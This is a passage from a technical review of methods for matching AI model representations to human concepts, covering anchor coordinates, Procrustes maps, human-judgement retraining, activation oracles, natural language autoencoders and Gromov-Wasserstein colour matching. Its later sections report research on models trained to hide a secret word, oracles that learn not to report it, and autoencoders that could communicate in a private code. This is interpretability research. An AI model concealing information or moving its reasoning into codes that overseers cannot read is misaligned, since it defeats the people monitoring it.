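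Svendsen and colleagues found large improvements, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and mistaken labels. A classifier trained on a small vision transformer and applied to RexNet's coordinates scored 56.7 out of 100 with random anchors and cosine similarity, and 78.6 with the new method. A classifier trained on RexNet's own representations scored 81.6. In a test with product reviews, the score of a classifier trained on a German model and applied to a French one rose from 67 to 92. They also measured how often a sentence's representation in one small language model was correctly matched to the same sentence's representation in another. For TinyLlama and GPT-2, the rate rose from 0.5% to 93%, though the sentences all came from templates.

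These comparisons changed both the anchors and the similarity measure, so Svendsen and colleagues also tested each change separately. With cosine similarity, learned anchors did about as well as random ones. Whitening with random anchors often did worse than the original method. Only learned anchors and whitening together brought the large gains in accuracy. The researchers suggest that random anchors may lie close to the centre of the space, where whitening leaves them with weak, noisy coordinates.

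Whitening protects against differences between models, but it does not remove the effect of the anchors. The table of weights becomes Σ⁻¹*M*Σ⁻¹, where *M* now uses the centred anchors. If the data already vary equally in all directions around zero, whitening changes nothing, and the doctors' anchors still put the cruel and kind messages only 0.30 apart. Whitening also makes the result depend on which texts the team uses to calculate *μ* and Σ.

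Learning the anchors helps more, because it tends to produce anchors at right angles, which spread the weight evenly. But learned anchors can only be mixtures of the examples provided. Every weighted average of the doctors' two reports lies between 0° and 10°, so learning can't produce an anchor at 90°. Svendsen and colleagues list this among the method's limits. The method also needs many examples. On the image task, performance levelled off at about 5,000 to 10,000 images, or roughly 5 to 15 for each dimension of the representation. Researchers can easily collect that many photographs, but a group of emergency doctors would struggle to write that many case descriptions.

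Other similarity measures can bring people's judgements into the coordinates. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, argue that straight-line distances don't account for the curved surface on which a model's representations lie. They draw a line from the input to each anchor, divide it into small steps and pass each step through the later part of the network. The distance is the total change in the network's output along the line.

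Many models don't have a suitable output, so one option Yu and colleagues propose is to train a small classifier on top of the model and measure changes in the classifier's scores. The distances then depend on the labels used to train the classifier. If the moderators had labelled its training texts as harmful or harmless, moving from the kind message to the cruel one would probably change the scores a great deal, even with the doctors' anchors. The team would have fixed the gap in the anchors, but its coordinates would now depend on the moderators' judgement about harm.

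### One set of anchors for five families of language models

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, applied anchors to whole language models. They compared one model from each of five families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. The anchors were 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 tests in HELM, a test suite for language models. Kim and Han subtracted the anchors' average before computing cosines, so the anchors also set the centre of the space.

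The study tested whether ten "behavioural axes", such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment, point the same way in different models. For each axis, the concept direction in a model's own space was the average representation of the positive prompts minus that of the negative prompts, over 100 pairs. Describing each direction by its cosine with each of the 300 anchors made directions from different models comparable.

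Directions for the same axis had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. Gemma matched the others fairly well on mathematics, at about 0.62, but its direction for factual questions pointed slightly the opposite way, with cosines between −0.11 and −0.14.

A cosine measured in anchor coordinates can overstate similarity. In the plane, the points at +60° and −60° have a cosine of −0.5, but in the coordinates from the doctors' anchors it rises to 0.95, because those anchors suppress the direction in which the points differ. The 0.79 may therefore overstate how well the models agree in directions that the HELM prompts cover poorly. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximize agreement between families, which would raise the figure further. Still, the same prompts gave only 0.19 for Gemma, so they don't produce high agreement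 for every model.

Kim and Han then tested whether a classifier trained on the anchor coordinates of four models could recognise the axes in a fifth. When the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, the classifier identified the correct axis out of ten for 83% of prompts on average. For Gemma, it was correct for only 16%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Separate classifiers distinguished positive from negative prompts within each axis. Their average score was 0.74 for Gemma and 0.95 for the other four models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

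These results depend on how the researchers defined the axes. For toxicity, the positive examples were toxic online comments, but the negative ones were news articles. The factual axis contrasted exam questions with opinion survey questions, and the mathematics axis contrasted school word problems with questions on other subjects. A direction that separates toxic comments from news articles may capture the difference between comments and articles as well as toxicity. The classifiers for these three axes were nearly perfect on the four similar models. Scores were lower for sentiment (0.88) and emotion (0.77), where the positive and negative examples came from the same dataset. Refusal, which was better matched because its harmful and harmless requests came from one collection, scored 0.95.

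The ten-choice test has a related problem, because the classifier could succeed by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. Kim and Han used only positive prompts, to keep the classifier from exploiting differences between the negative sets, but the positives for most axes came from different datasets. Only gender bias and racial bias shared a dataset, and these were the two axes the classifier confused. On Mistral, it correctly classified every gender-bias prompt but only 1% of the racial-bias prompts. Kim and Han conclude that the two kinds of bias occupy a common region of the space, but one would expect the same result from a classifier that identifies datasets.

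Kim and Han varied the number of anchors from 75 to 600, and accuracy on the ten-way test with Mistral stayed between 83% and 84%. They conclude that the method works with a small set of anchors, which saves computation because the model has to be run on every anchor. But every set came from the same 15 tests in the same proportions. Forty per cent of the prompts came from tests of safety or toxicity, so each set gave extra weight to whatever distinguishes such prompts from one another. Three of the tests also supplied positive examples for the axes, although no prompt was used as both an anchor and a positive example.

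### Where the anchors come from

Adding anchors from the same source mostly makes the same table of weights more precise. As the number of anchors grows, *M* divided by that number settles towards a fixed average for the source, just as a larger opinion poll settles towards the views of the population it samples. This helps explain why 75 HELM prompts did almost as well as 600. With another source, the average would be different. Ten thousand reports from emergency doctors would give very precise estimates of the doctors' distances, but wouldn't bring those distances any closer to the moderators'.

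Researchers know much more about how many anchors to use and how to pick them from a given collection than about what happens when the collection changes. One of the four selection rules that Moschella and colleagues tried hints at the effect, because choosing frequent words amounts to using a smaller collection. When they limited the anchors to the 1,000 most frequent words, after skipping the first 400, the score in one direction fell from 0.94 to 0.84. With the 5,000 most frequent words, it was 0.92. Common words seem to capture some differences between rarer words poorly.

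Their test with product reviews comes closest to changing who supplied the anchors. It used separate language models for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. A classifier learned to tell good reviews from bad ones in one language, then did the same task in another. In one version, the anchors were English reviews written by shoppers, along with machine translations of them. In the other, they were 768 sentences written by Wikipedia editors and available in all four languages.

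When the classifier was tested in the language it was trained on, the choice of anchors changed its F1 score by less than one point, as expected if training can undo the stretching. When it was tested in another language, using reviews as anchors gave higher scores than using Wikipedia sentences in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average gain over all 12 was 5.5 points. The largest gap was for a classifier trained on Japanese and tested on French reviews, which scored 76.5 with the reviews as anchors and 63.9 with the Wikipedia sentences.

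Moschella and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of anchors. Maiorca explains that Wikipedia anchors work because encyclopedia articles and product reviews share grammar and broad patterns of meaning, which a model trained on varied text has already learned. Both points are fair, since either set of anchors did far better than the models' original coordinates in nearly every combination. But a loss of 12 points is not small, and the task was an easy test. Shoppers and encyclopedia editors presumably agree on whether "broke after two days" is a complaint, whereas doctors and moderators might disagree about what counts as harm.

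The two sets of examples also differed in subject and translation quality, not only in who wrote them, because one set was translated automatically and the other came from sentences already matched across languages. The study by Fu and colleagues gives another reason to expect an effect, since languages looked more or less alike depending on the anchor words. But they chose all those words themselves and did not compare words chosen by different groups.

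A direct test would change only the group that writes the anchors and keep the model, the number of anchors, the selection rule and the similarity measure the same. Researchers could ask doctors and moderators to describe the same 300 events, compute each group's distances for a common set of new texts, and see how often the nearest neighbours differ. They would also need to compare two random halves of one group's anchors, because even sets from the same group will differ somewhat. If the groups differ by more than the halves do, the gap comes from how each group describes an event. If the gap appears only when the groups also choose their own events, it comes from which events each group thinks to mention.

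## Fitting a translation from paired examples

A translation map takes points directly from one space to another, without anchor coordinates. To fit one, a team collects pairs of points that stand for the same thing, such as two models' representations of the same sentence. It then looks for the function that best maps the first point of each pair to the second. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) reports that this works between separately trained networks as long as the content of the data stays the same. It also compares several kinds of function, from rotations to affine maps.

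### The best rotation

The simplest case allows only rotations and reflections, which leave distances unchanged. Let *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ be the two points of pair *i*. The *orthogonal Procrustes problem* is to find the rotation or reflection *R* that minimizes Σ‖*Rx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖².

Because *R* doesn't change lengths, making this sum small is the same as making Σ *y*ᵢᵀ*Rx*ᵢ large. The pairs affect that quantity only through one table, *C* = Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition writes any table as *C* = *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations or reflections and *S* has numbers *s*₁, *s*₂, … on its diagonal, none of them negative, and zeros elsewhere. The quantity to maximise becomes Σ *s*ₖ*z*ₖ, where the *z*ₖ are the diagonal entries of *U*ᵀ*RV*. No entry of a rotation or reflection can exceed 1, so the best choice makes every *z*ₖ equal to 1, which gives

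*R* = *UV*ᵀ

The psychometrician Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. If *UV*ᵀ includes a reflection but the team wants a pure rotation, they reverse the sign of the column of *U* that goes with the smallest *s*ₖ.

Studdiford and colleagues used a version that also allows shifting and uniform scaling to compare 77 language models with people. For each model, they placed 128 objects in a 30-dimensional space and fitted it to the human space. They scored the match as 1 minus the ratio of the remaining squared error to the total variation in the human space. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher than models without that training. The score measures how well the 128 objects line up, so it doesn't show where a concept outside the list would be placed.

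### What too few pairs leave open

Suppose a team fits a map between two planes using a single pair, "dog", which is at (1, 0) in both. A map that leaves every point in place fits this pair perfectly. So does a reflection across the horizontal axis, because (1, 0) lies on that axis. If "harm" is at (0, 1) in the first plane, the first map leaves it there and the reflection sends it to (0, −1). The team can't tell from the "dog" pair which position is correct.

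Ruling out reflections settles the matter in the plane but not in three dimensions, where the team can still turn the space by any angle around the line through "dog". In *d* dimensions, *k* independent pairs leave (*d* − *k*)(*d* − *k* − 1)/2 angles free. With 100 pairs in 768 dimensions, a common size for a small model, that is 222,778 angles out of 294,528. In the Procrustes solution, the free directions have *s*ₖ = 0, so any *z*ₖ will do. The software returns a rotation anyway, and nothing in the output warns the user that most of it is arbitrary. (Methods that match spaces without any pairs need some other clue, such as the shape of the cloud of points.)

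A general linear map has more freedom than a rotation because it can also stretch the space unevenly. The team chooses a table of weights *W* and a shift *b* to minimise Σ‖*Wx*ᵢ + *b* − *y*ᵢ‖². This fits the given pairs at least as well as a rotation, but it also fits their errors. The usual remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty such as λ‖*W* − *W*₀‖² that pulls the weights towards a default *W*₀. If the pairs don't cover a direction, the map shrinks it to zero when the default is zero and leaves it unchanged when the default is the identity.

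The doctors' two reports in the invented case, at 0° and 10°, show how this works. Leaving out the shift, two independent pairs determine a linear map of the plane exactly. But the reports barely differ in hostility, so an error of 0.05 in where the second report's partner lies becomes an error of 0.29 in where the map sends the hostile direction. Adding a penalty reduces this error at a price. If the pairs give a direction the weight *s* in the table Σ *xx*ᵀ, which also set the distances between anchor coordinates, the fitted map is a mixture:

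*s*/(*s* + λ) × what the pairs imply + λ/(*s* + λ) × the default

With λ = 0.1, the doctors' pairs count for 95% of the fit along the direction midway between their reports, but only 13% at right angles to it, which is nearly the hostile direction. The doctors' map of hostility therefore mostly reflects the default that the team chose, rather than the doctors' view. The moderators' two posts, at 0° and 90°, would count for 91% in every direction.

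### Several translations can be sound

Even a translation that fits the paired examples perfectly may not settle what the terms mean. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a person if running the model and translating its output into the person's terms gives the same answer as translating the inputs and letting the person work out the answer. A translation is *sound* if each symbol applies to the same objects before and after translation. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not if the objects include a red thing that isn't a one.

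More than one translation can pass this test. This doesn't matter if the alternatives are synonyms, such as "one" and "unum". But soundness is relative to a set of objects, so two different concepts can both pass if they cover the same objects in that set. In the doctors' examples, where a surgeon opening a chest counts as harmless, "harm" and "clinical error" apply to the same cases. A threat from the moderators' collection would distinguish them, since it is harmful but not a clinical error.

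According to Barbiero and colleagues, researchers usually look for a sound translation by bringing the model's concept assignments close to a reference set, often human labels. Only labels on items where the candidate translations disagree can help choose between them, so a thousand more clinical errors would not help, because the candidates agree on those. No one can check every input, since even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

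### Retraining vision models on human judgements

People have no coordinates to offer as the second half of a pair, so a map towards human concepts has to fit their judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They measured the similarity *S* of two images by the product of their mapped points, (*Wx*ᵢ + *b*)ᵀ(*Wx*ⱼ + *b*), and converted the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that *i* and *j* are the closest pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

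exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ))

A recorded answer is a single choice and doesn't show how divided people would be. The researchers therefore first fitted a statistical model of the choices, then matched *W* and *b* to its estimated probabilities. Rotating all the mapped points leaves every similarity unchanged, so the judgements alone cannot determine *W*. The fit again relies on a penalty, which pulls *W* towards a multiple of the identity and also keeps images that were close neighbours in the original model close together.

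The mapped model, a large network called SigLIP-So400m, agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, up from 44.2% before the mapping. Muttenthaler and colleagues then used it as a "teacher" for other models because, as Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a powerful vision model retrained directly on so few images overfits them and loses many of its earlier skills. The researchers sorted about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters in the teacher's space. They generated ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities. They then retrained several "student" models to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

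After alignment, the students' spaces grouped objects more as most people would. In one standard classifier, lizards moved away from plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds and closer to other animals. When choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most unaligned vision models pick the cat.

To test the retrained models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people. On triplets from three broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority on 35% to 57% of triplets, and the retrained ones on 66% to 69%. A typical participant agreed with the majority of the others on 62%. A model fitted to pooled answers is good at predicting the most popular one, which any particular person often doesn't choose, so the higher agreement doesn't make the retrained models more humanlike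 than people. The retrained models were also less certain on triplets that took people longer to answer. When the researchers trained simple classifiers with one labelled image per class, the retrained models did better than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons.

Some of these gains came from the teacher itself rather than from people's judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this by retraining the same students with a teacher that had never been fitted to human choices. The table gives percentage agreement with people on THINGS triplets.

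| Student model | Before retraining | Unfitted teacher | Teacher fitted to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (image classifier) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| CapPa (trained to write captions) | 40.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP-B (trained on images and text) | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| DINOv2 (trained on images alone) | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |

About half of the image classifier's gain came without any human judgements, while all of DINOv2's gain depended on them. Most of the improvement in learning from one labelled image came from the teacher and the retraining method, though human judgements added a small, consistent benefit.

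### When a few judgements become millions

The teacher roughly doubled the number of answers, from 4.7 million to ten million, but it multiplied the number of images by almost 700. People were never asked about most of those images, so the teacher's answers about them are extrapolated from 1,854 objects. On separate sets of similarity ratings, retraining improved agreement with people about animals and cars but made no apparent difference for fruits, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

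A smaller group would have more trouble. Suppose emergency doctors judged the similarity of 60 case reports, and a team used those judgements to fit a teacher with 1,152-number representations like SigLIP-So400m's. Sixty points span at most 60 directions, so the penalty would determine what happens in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 1,092. New medical reports would probably overlap substantially with the 60 directions, so the doctors' judgements would still have some influence. But if the teacher then answered ten million questions, many of its answers would come from the original model's geometry, even though the dataset would be attributed to the doctors. Any quirk in the 60 cases could also affect those answers. If every overdose in them happened to involve a child, the teacher might treat overdoses and paediatrics as one subject.

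If the doctors were part of a larger pool and gave 5% of the judgements, they would have about 5% of the influence on the fit. The teacher's probabilities could still show that people split 95 to 5 on a triplet, but not that the same people were in the minority each time. Retraining did make the students' spaces much more alike, but their agreement wouldn't help to detect this pattern, because they all learned from one teacher.

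The published tests would not have revealed this either. Their 473 participants came from Prolific, another website for paid online tasks, and had to be between 18 and 50 and fluent in English. Their average age was 32. The gains therefore carry over from one pool of online workers to another. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's representations may vary between individuals and cultures. A team that cares about a particular group could hold back some of that group's judgements, on items unlike those used for fitting, and check the teacher against them before generating anything.

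### From images to captions

Other maps lead into a space shared with text, so a user can look for a concept by typing its name. In an early example, *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) mapped other vision models to CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption land close together in one space. They ran each ImageNet training photograph through a vision model and through CLIP's image network, which gave them over a million pairs without any new labelling. They then fitted an affine map from the vision model's space to CLIP's by least squares. To find "red food", they inserted the phrase into templates such as "a photo of …", ran the results through CLIP's text network and averaged the outputs. They could then compare any mapped image with that average by cosine similarity.

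The method worked well for visible things. For "red food", the best-matching ImageNet class was the American lobster, and the worst-matching pictures in that class showed uncooked lobsters. The researchers also translated in the other direction, from the vectors that three image classifiers use for their classes into short captions. People judged that the captions described the right class more than 92% of the time.

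Moayeri and colleagues' method, which they call example-free because the user needn't collect pictures of each concept, still depends on examples: the captioned images on which OpenAI trained CLIP. The reference group is therefore whoever wrote the captions. Captions mostly describe what is visible. A photograph of a nurse giving ten times the right dose would probably have a caption about a nurse and a drip, so a map through CLIP would have little chance of placing it near "harm".

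Researchers still use such maps. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) also builds each concept vector by averaging a set of captions, and notes that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. An image can therefore be closer to one caption than to another without being very close to either. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) compares mapped features with a list of candidate descriptions that a language model and a vision-language model help to write. The method cannot return a description, such as "wrong dose", that is not on the list.

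### Models that describe representations in words

Researchers also train language models to translate representations, which they usually call activations, into ordinary sentences. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations, mainly about the instructions behind a conversation, and later work has covered a wider range of questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert vectors from the model under study into the prompt of a second model, the oracle, alongside a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder in the prompt, they add the vector *v* to the oracle's own representation *h*, scaled to the same length:

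*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

The oracle is then trained to give the right answer. Each training example pairs a point in the latent space with a question and answer in English, so it works like an anchor, or like one pair in a Procrustes fit.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three types. The first type consists of questions about hidden instructions in artificial conversations, such as what tone the assistant should take. The second consists of yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the passage that produced the vectors, which requires no labels. They tested the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival method that also uses the model's internals.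 Adding more types of training example usually helped, and ten of twelve combinations of model and test did best with the full mixture.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a different mixture, with 37.5% questions about the user, 37.5% prediction of surrounding text, 20% prediction of the model's responses and 5% prediction of its next reasoning step. Karvonen and colleagues varied the types of task but not the people who wrote the answers. If doctors wrote the answers to "Does this text describe harm?" for one oracle and moderators wrote them for another, the two oracles would presumably disagree about the same vector. An oracle trained on human answers could also learn to report what people would believe about a text, even where the model represents something else.

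Training examples can also teach an oracle to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were hiding a word such as "moon" or "leaf". In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with other secrets named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Simple classifiers could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had the information but had learned not to report it, probably because the word was present throughout training but was hardly ever the answer. An affine map has a similar weakness, since its shift *b* can absorb whatever all the pairs have in common. For the same reason, a set of examples in which every text is harmful would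 be a poor way to teach an oracle about harm.

Fluent answers may also depend little on the vectors. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations contained nothing that a model couldn't get from the input text. Such descriptions can also be incomplete or wrong, so *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the job in two. One model reconstructs the source text from the vector without access to the question, so the question can't influence the reconstruction. Another model then answers using only the reconstruction. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one model to describe the activations of several others. Its experiments suggest that the adapter, which converts each model's vectors into a form the describing model can use, is essential for recovering facts about the particular input.

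Natural language autoencoders appear not to need question-and-answer pairs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The score is how closely the rebuilt vector resembles the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*), so nobody has to supply a correct description.

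But a private code would score just as well as ordinary English if both models used it. As with the upside-down plane, the score can be perfect even though the meaning is wrong. The starting point favours English. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first train on pairs of an activation and a summary by Anthropic's model Claude of the preceding text.

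*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much those starting pairs matter by asking Claude for bad guesses instead, such as a description of dogs for a baking recipe. After training, the autoencoder rebuilt vectors almost as accurately as one started from sensible descriptions, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Even with a sensible start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that its descriptions became more informative during training, and it is not yet clear whether the failure also occurs in larger models. If it does, the meaning of the descriptions depends mainly on the summaries used at the start. The reference group for those summaries is a language model, so people influence them only indirectly, through the text and feedback Anthropic used to train it.

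## Matching concepts without paired examples

Parallel anchors and translation maps both start from pairs that someone has matched. Researchers can try to avoid this by comparing how two sets of concepts are organised. If people judge red to be close to pink and far from green, researchers can search a model's space for a point with the same pattern of near and distant neighbours, without being told which point is red. Roads and Love, who collected the ImageNet-HSJ judgements, argued for this approach in another 2020 paper, *Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems*. On their account, each concept has a distinctive pattern of similarities within one system, such as images, and much the same pattern recurs in other systems, such as text. Matching should therefore get easier as the number of concepts grows, because each pattern contains more comparisons.

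### How Gromov-Wasserstein matching works

*Gromov-Wasserstein matching*, which the mathematician Facundo Mémoli set out in 2011, turns this idea into a calculation. It starts from two tables. In the human table, *D*ᵢⱼ is people's judgment of how different items *i* and *j* are. In the model's table, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between points *k* and *l*. Neither table compares a human item with a model point.

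The next step is to look for a third table, Γ, in which Γᵢₖ is the share of item *i* assigned to point *k*. This is a *soft* assignment, because an item can be split between several points. With *n* items and *n* points, each item has a total weight of 1/*n* to give out, and each point receives 1/*n*. The best assignment is the one that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

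The sum runs over every choice of two items and two points. A term is large if the assignment sends *i* to *k* and *j* to *l* but the two distances differ.

Suppose people put an overdose 1 unit from a missed stroke, the missed stroke 2 units from a threat, and the overdose 3 units from the threat. Suppose also that a model has three unlabelled points, with *P* 2 units from *Q*, *Q* 1 unit from *R*, and *P* 3 units from *R*. If *P* is the threat, *Q* the missed stroke and *R* the overdose, all the distances agree and the sum is 0. Swapping the threat and the overdose makes two of the three distances wrong by 1, so the sum is 4/9. The other four one-to-one matches also get some distances wrong, so the distances alone are enough to identify all three points.

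Three items can be matched one-to-one in only six ways, but 93 items can be matched in about 10¹⁴⁴ ways, far too many to try. Researchers therefore start from a random assignment and improve it in small steps. This can end in a local optimum, an assignment that no small change improves even though a better one exists. To make the search easier, they usually subtract a term ε*H*(Γ), where *H* is the entropy of the assignment, so that more spread-out assignments score better. They repeat the search hundreds of times with different starting points and values of ε, and keep the assignment with the smallest sum. They look at the labels only after this, to calculate the *matching rate*, the percentage of items whose largest weight went to the correct point.

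### Symmetric structures have several best matches

Suppose people place an injury, no change and a recovery evenly along a line, so that the distances are 1, 1 and 2. Swapping injury and recovery leaves these distances unchanged, so a match that swaps them scores exactly as well as the correct one, and more computation can't distinguish the two. In general, any relabelling of the items that leaves the table of distances unchanged produces another match with the same score. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a perfect colour wheel would have 24 best matches, from twelve rotations and their mirror images.

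In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen describes a thought experiment with the same difficulty. A version of the experiment goes back to John Locke. A tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa, yet both call tomatoes red and grass green. If the colours formed a perfectly symmetric structure, judgements of similarity could never reveal the swap.

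Adding an item can break a symmetry. If people also judge a bruise, and place it halfway between the injury and no change, reversing the line no longer gives the same distances, so the correct match becomes the only best one. The choice of items therefore affects whether a structure has a unique match. If a structure is nearly symmetric, a little noise in the ratings can make the wrong match score better than the right one.

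### Ninety-three colours and two groups of people

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues tried the method on colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), which *Scientific Reports* published in 2024. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who rated how different two colours were on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers then averaged each group's ratings for every pair among 93 colours.

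OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rated the same pairs five times each. The researchers gave them hex codes, the six-character labels that specify colours on web pages, instead of showing them the colours. Two simple baselines used no language model. One was distance in RGB, which describes a colour as a mixture of red, green and blue. The other was a standard formula for colour differences in LAB, a colour space designed to reflect human vision.

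| Comparison | Correlation between tables | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| Typical vision and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| Typical vision and LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Red-green colour blindness and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.08% |
| Typical vision and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Typical vision and RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Typical vision and red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's structure matched that of people with typical vision for 85 of the 93 colours. It matched the colour-blind group's for one colour, the number expected from guessing. The correlations barely show this gap because researchers line up the two tables before computing them, red with red and blue with blue. A correlation can then be high if the broad groups of colours are in the right places, even when the finer distinctions within them are wrong.

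In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues matched pairs of non-overlapping samples, each with 128 participants. On average, 51% of colours matched between two samples with typical vision, 57% between two colour-blind samples, and 3.8% between one sample of each kind. Both groups judged the same colours under the same instructions, and the researchers applied the same method to both, so the low match between groups comes from the people judging. Erratic answers from colour-blind people don't explain it, because they share a structure at least as consistently as other people do, although in theirs the reds and greens lie close together.

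GPT-4's matching rate of 91.4% is higher than the 51% between two samples of people with typical vision, but its comparison used all 426 participants, and averages over more people contain less noise. The difference therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is more typical than people. GPT-4's ratings have a correlation of 0.67 with colour-blind people's, so the two are related despite a matching rate of 1.08%. The matching rate is a strict measure, since moving every colour to its neighbour would reduce it to zero.

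Kawakita and colleagues point out that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 probably learned mostly from English text, so a shared background may have helped the match. Most of that text presumably also came from people with typical colour vision. A team that used GPT-4's colour structure as "the" human one would have adopted the majority's structure without choosing to. The study compared ratings rather than internal representations.

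### Newer models and larger sets of items

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and tests of newer language models have mostly measured other things. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) scores models on whether they order colour differences as the CIEDE2000 formula does. It reports scores of 92% for GPT-5.4, 88% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 75% and 79% for four versions of Qwen. The same formula served as the LAB baseline and matched only 4.3% of colours with people's, so a model could get a perfect score and still fail to match human judgements colour by colour.

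Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked newer models that accept images to rate all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space for each model, then rotated and stretched each space to fit the human one. The average correlation per dimension was about 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. However, they fitted the spaces knowing which points represented the same rock, so the result doesn't show that structure alone would have been enough to match them. GPT-4o's match on the red-green dimension also depended on the number of dimensions in its space, rising from 0.32 with eight to 0.80 with ten.

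Image models have been tested more directly. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used Gromov-Wasserstein matching in 2025 to compare human colour judgements with 16 networks. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) adds that only the CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, came close to people on fine distinctions among the study's 93 colours.

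Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, ran the same kind of test on the 1,854 THINGS objects with 27 image models. The best CLIP models matched about 20% of objects, compared with about 0.05% for guessing, and one reached 26%. Some models trained on labelled photographs matched about 10%. Models trained on images alone, without labels or captions, did no better than chance, even though most of them had correlations of about 0.4 with the human table, compared with about 0.5 for CLIP. The best CLIP models also placed about half of the objects in the right broad category, such as food or tools.

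These models apparently learn human distinctions between objects from human-written captions and labels. If so, the training examples partly replace paired examples. The drop from 91% of colours to 20% of objects suggests that adding items doesn't always make matching easier, although the two studies used different models and kinds of judgement.

The labels also influenced some results more directly. When Takahashi and colleagues kept the assignment with the smallest sum, most of the models trained with labels or captions matched people at roughly chance level. When they chose the attempt with the highest matching rate out of 500, most of those models reached about 10%. They report both figures and allowed for the selection when estimating chance. But choosing an assignment by its matching rate requires the correct answers, which a team matching an unknown space wouldn't have.

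### Translating between text models without pairs

Gromov-Wasserstein matching, as used in these studies, needs the same items on both sides. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with vec2vec, a method for translating between models that turn text passages into vectors. They trained each translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages.

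A vec2vec translator consists of small networks that map vectors from either model into a common space, and from there into either model's space. It is trained without pairs, using several goals instead. Translated vectors should be so similar to real ones that a network trained to tell them apart can't. A vector should return almost unchanged after going to the common space and back, or to the other model's space and back. Passages should also be as similar to one another after translation as they were before. If the space were perfectly symmetric, a translation that wrongly swapped its two halves could meet all of these goals, so the method depends on real embeddings being asymmetric.

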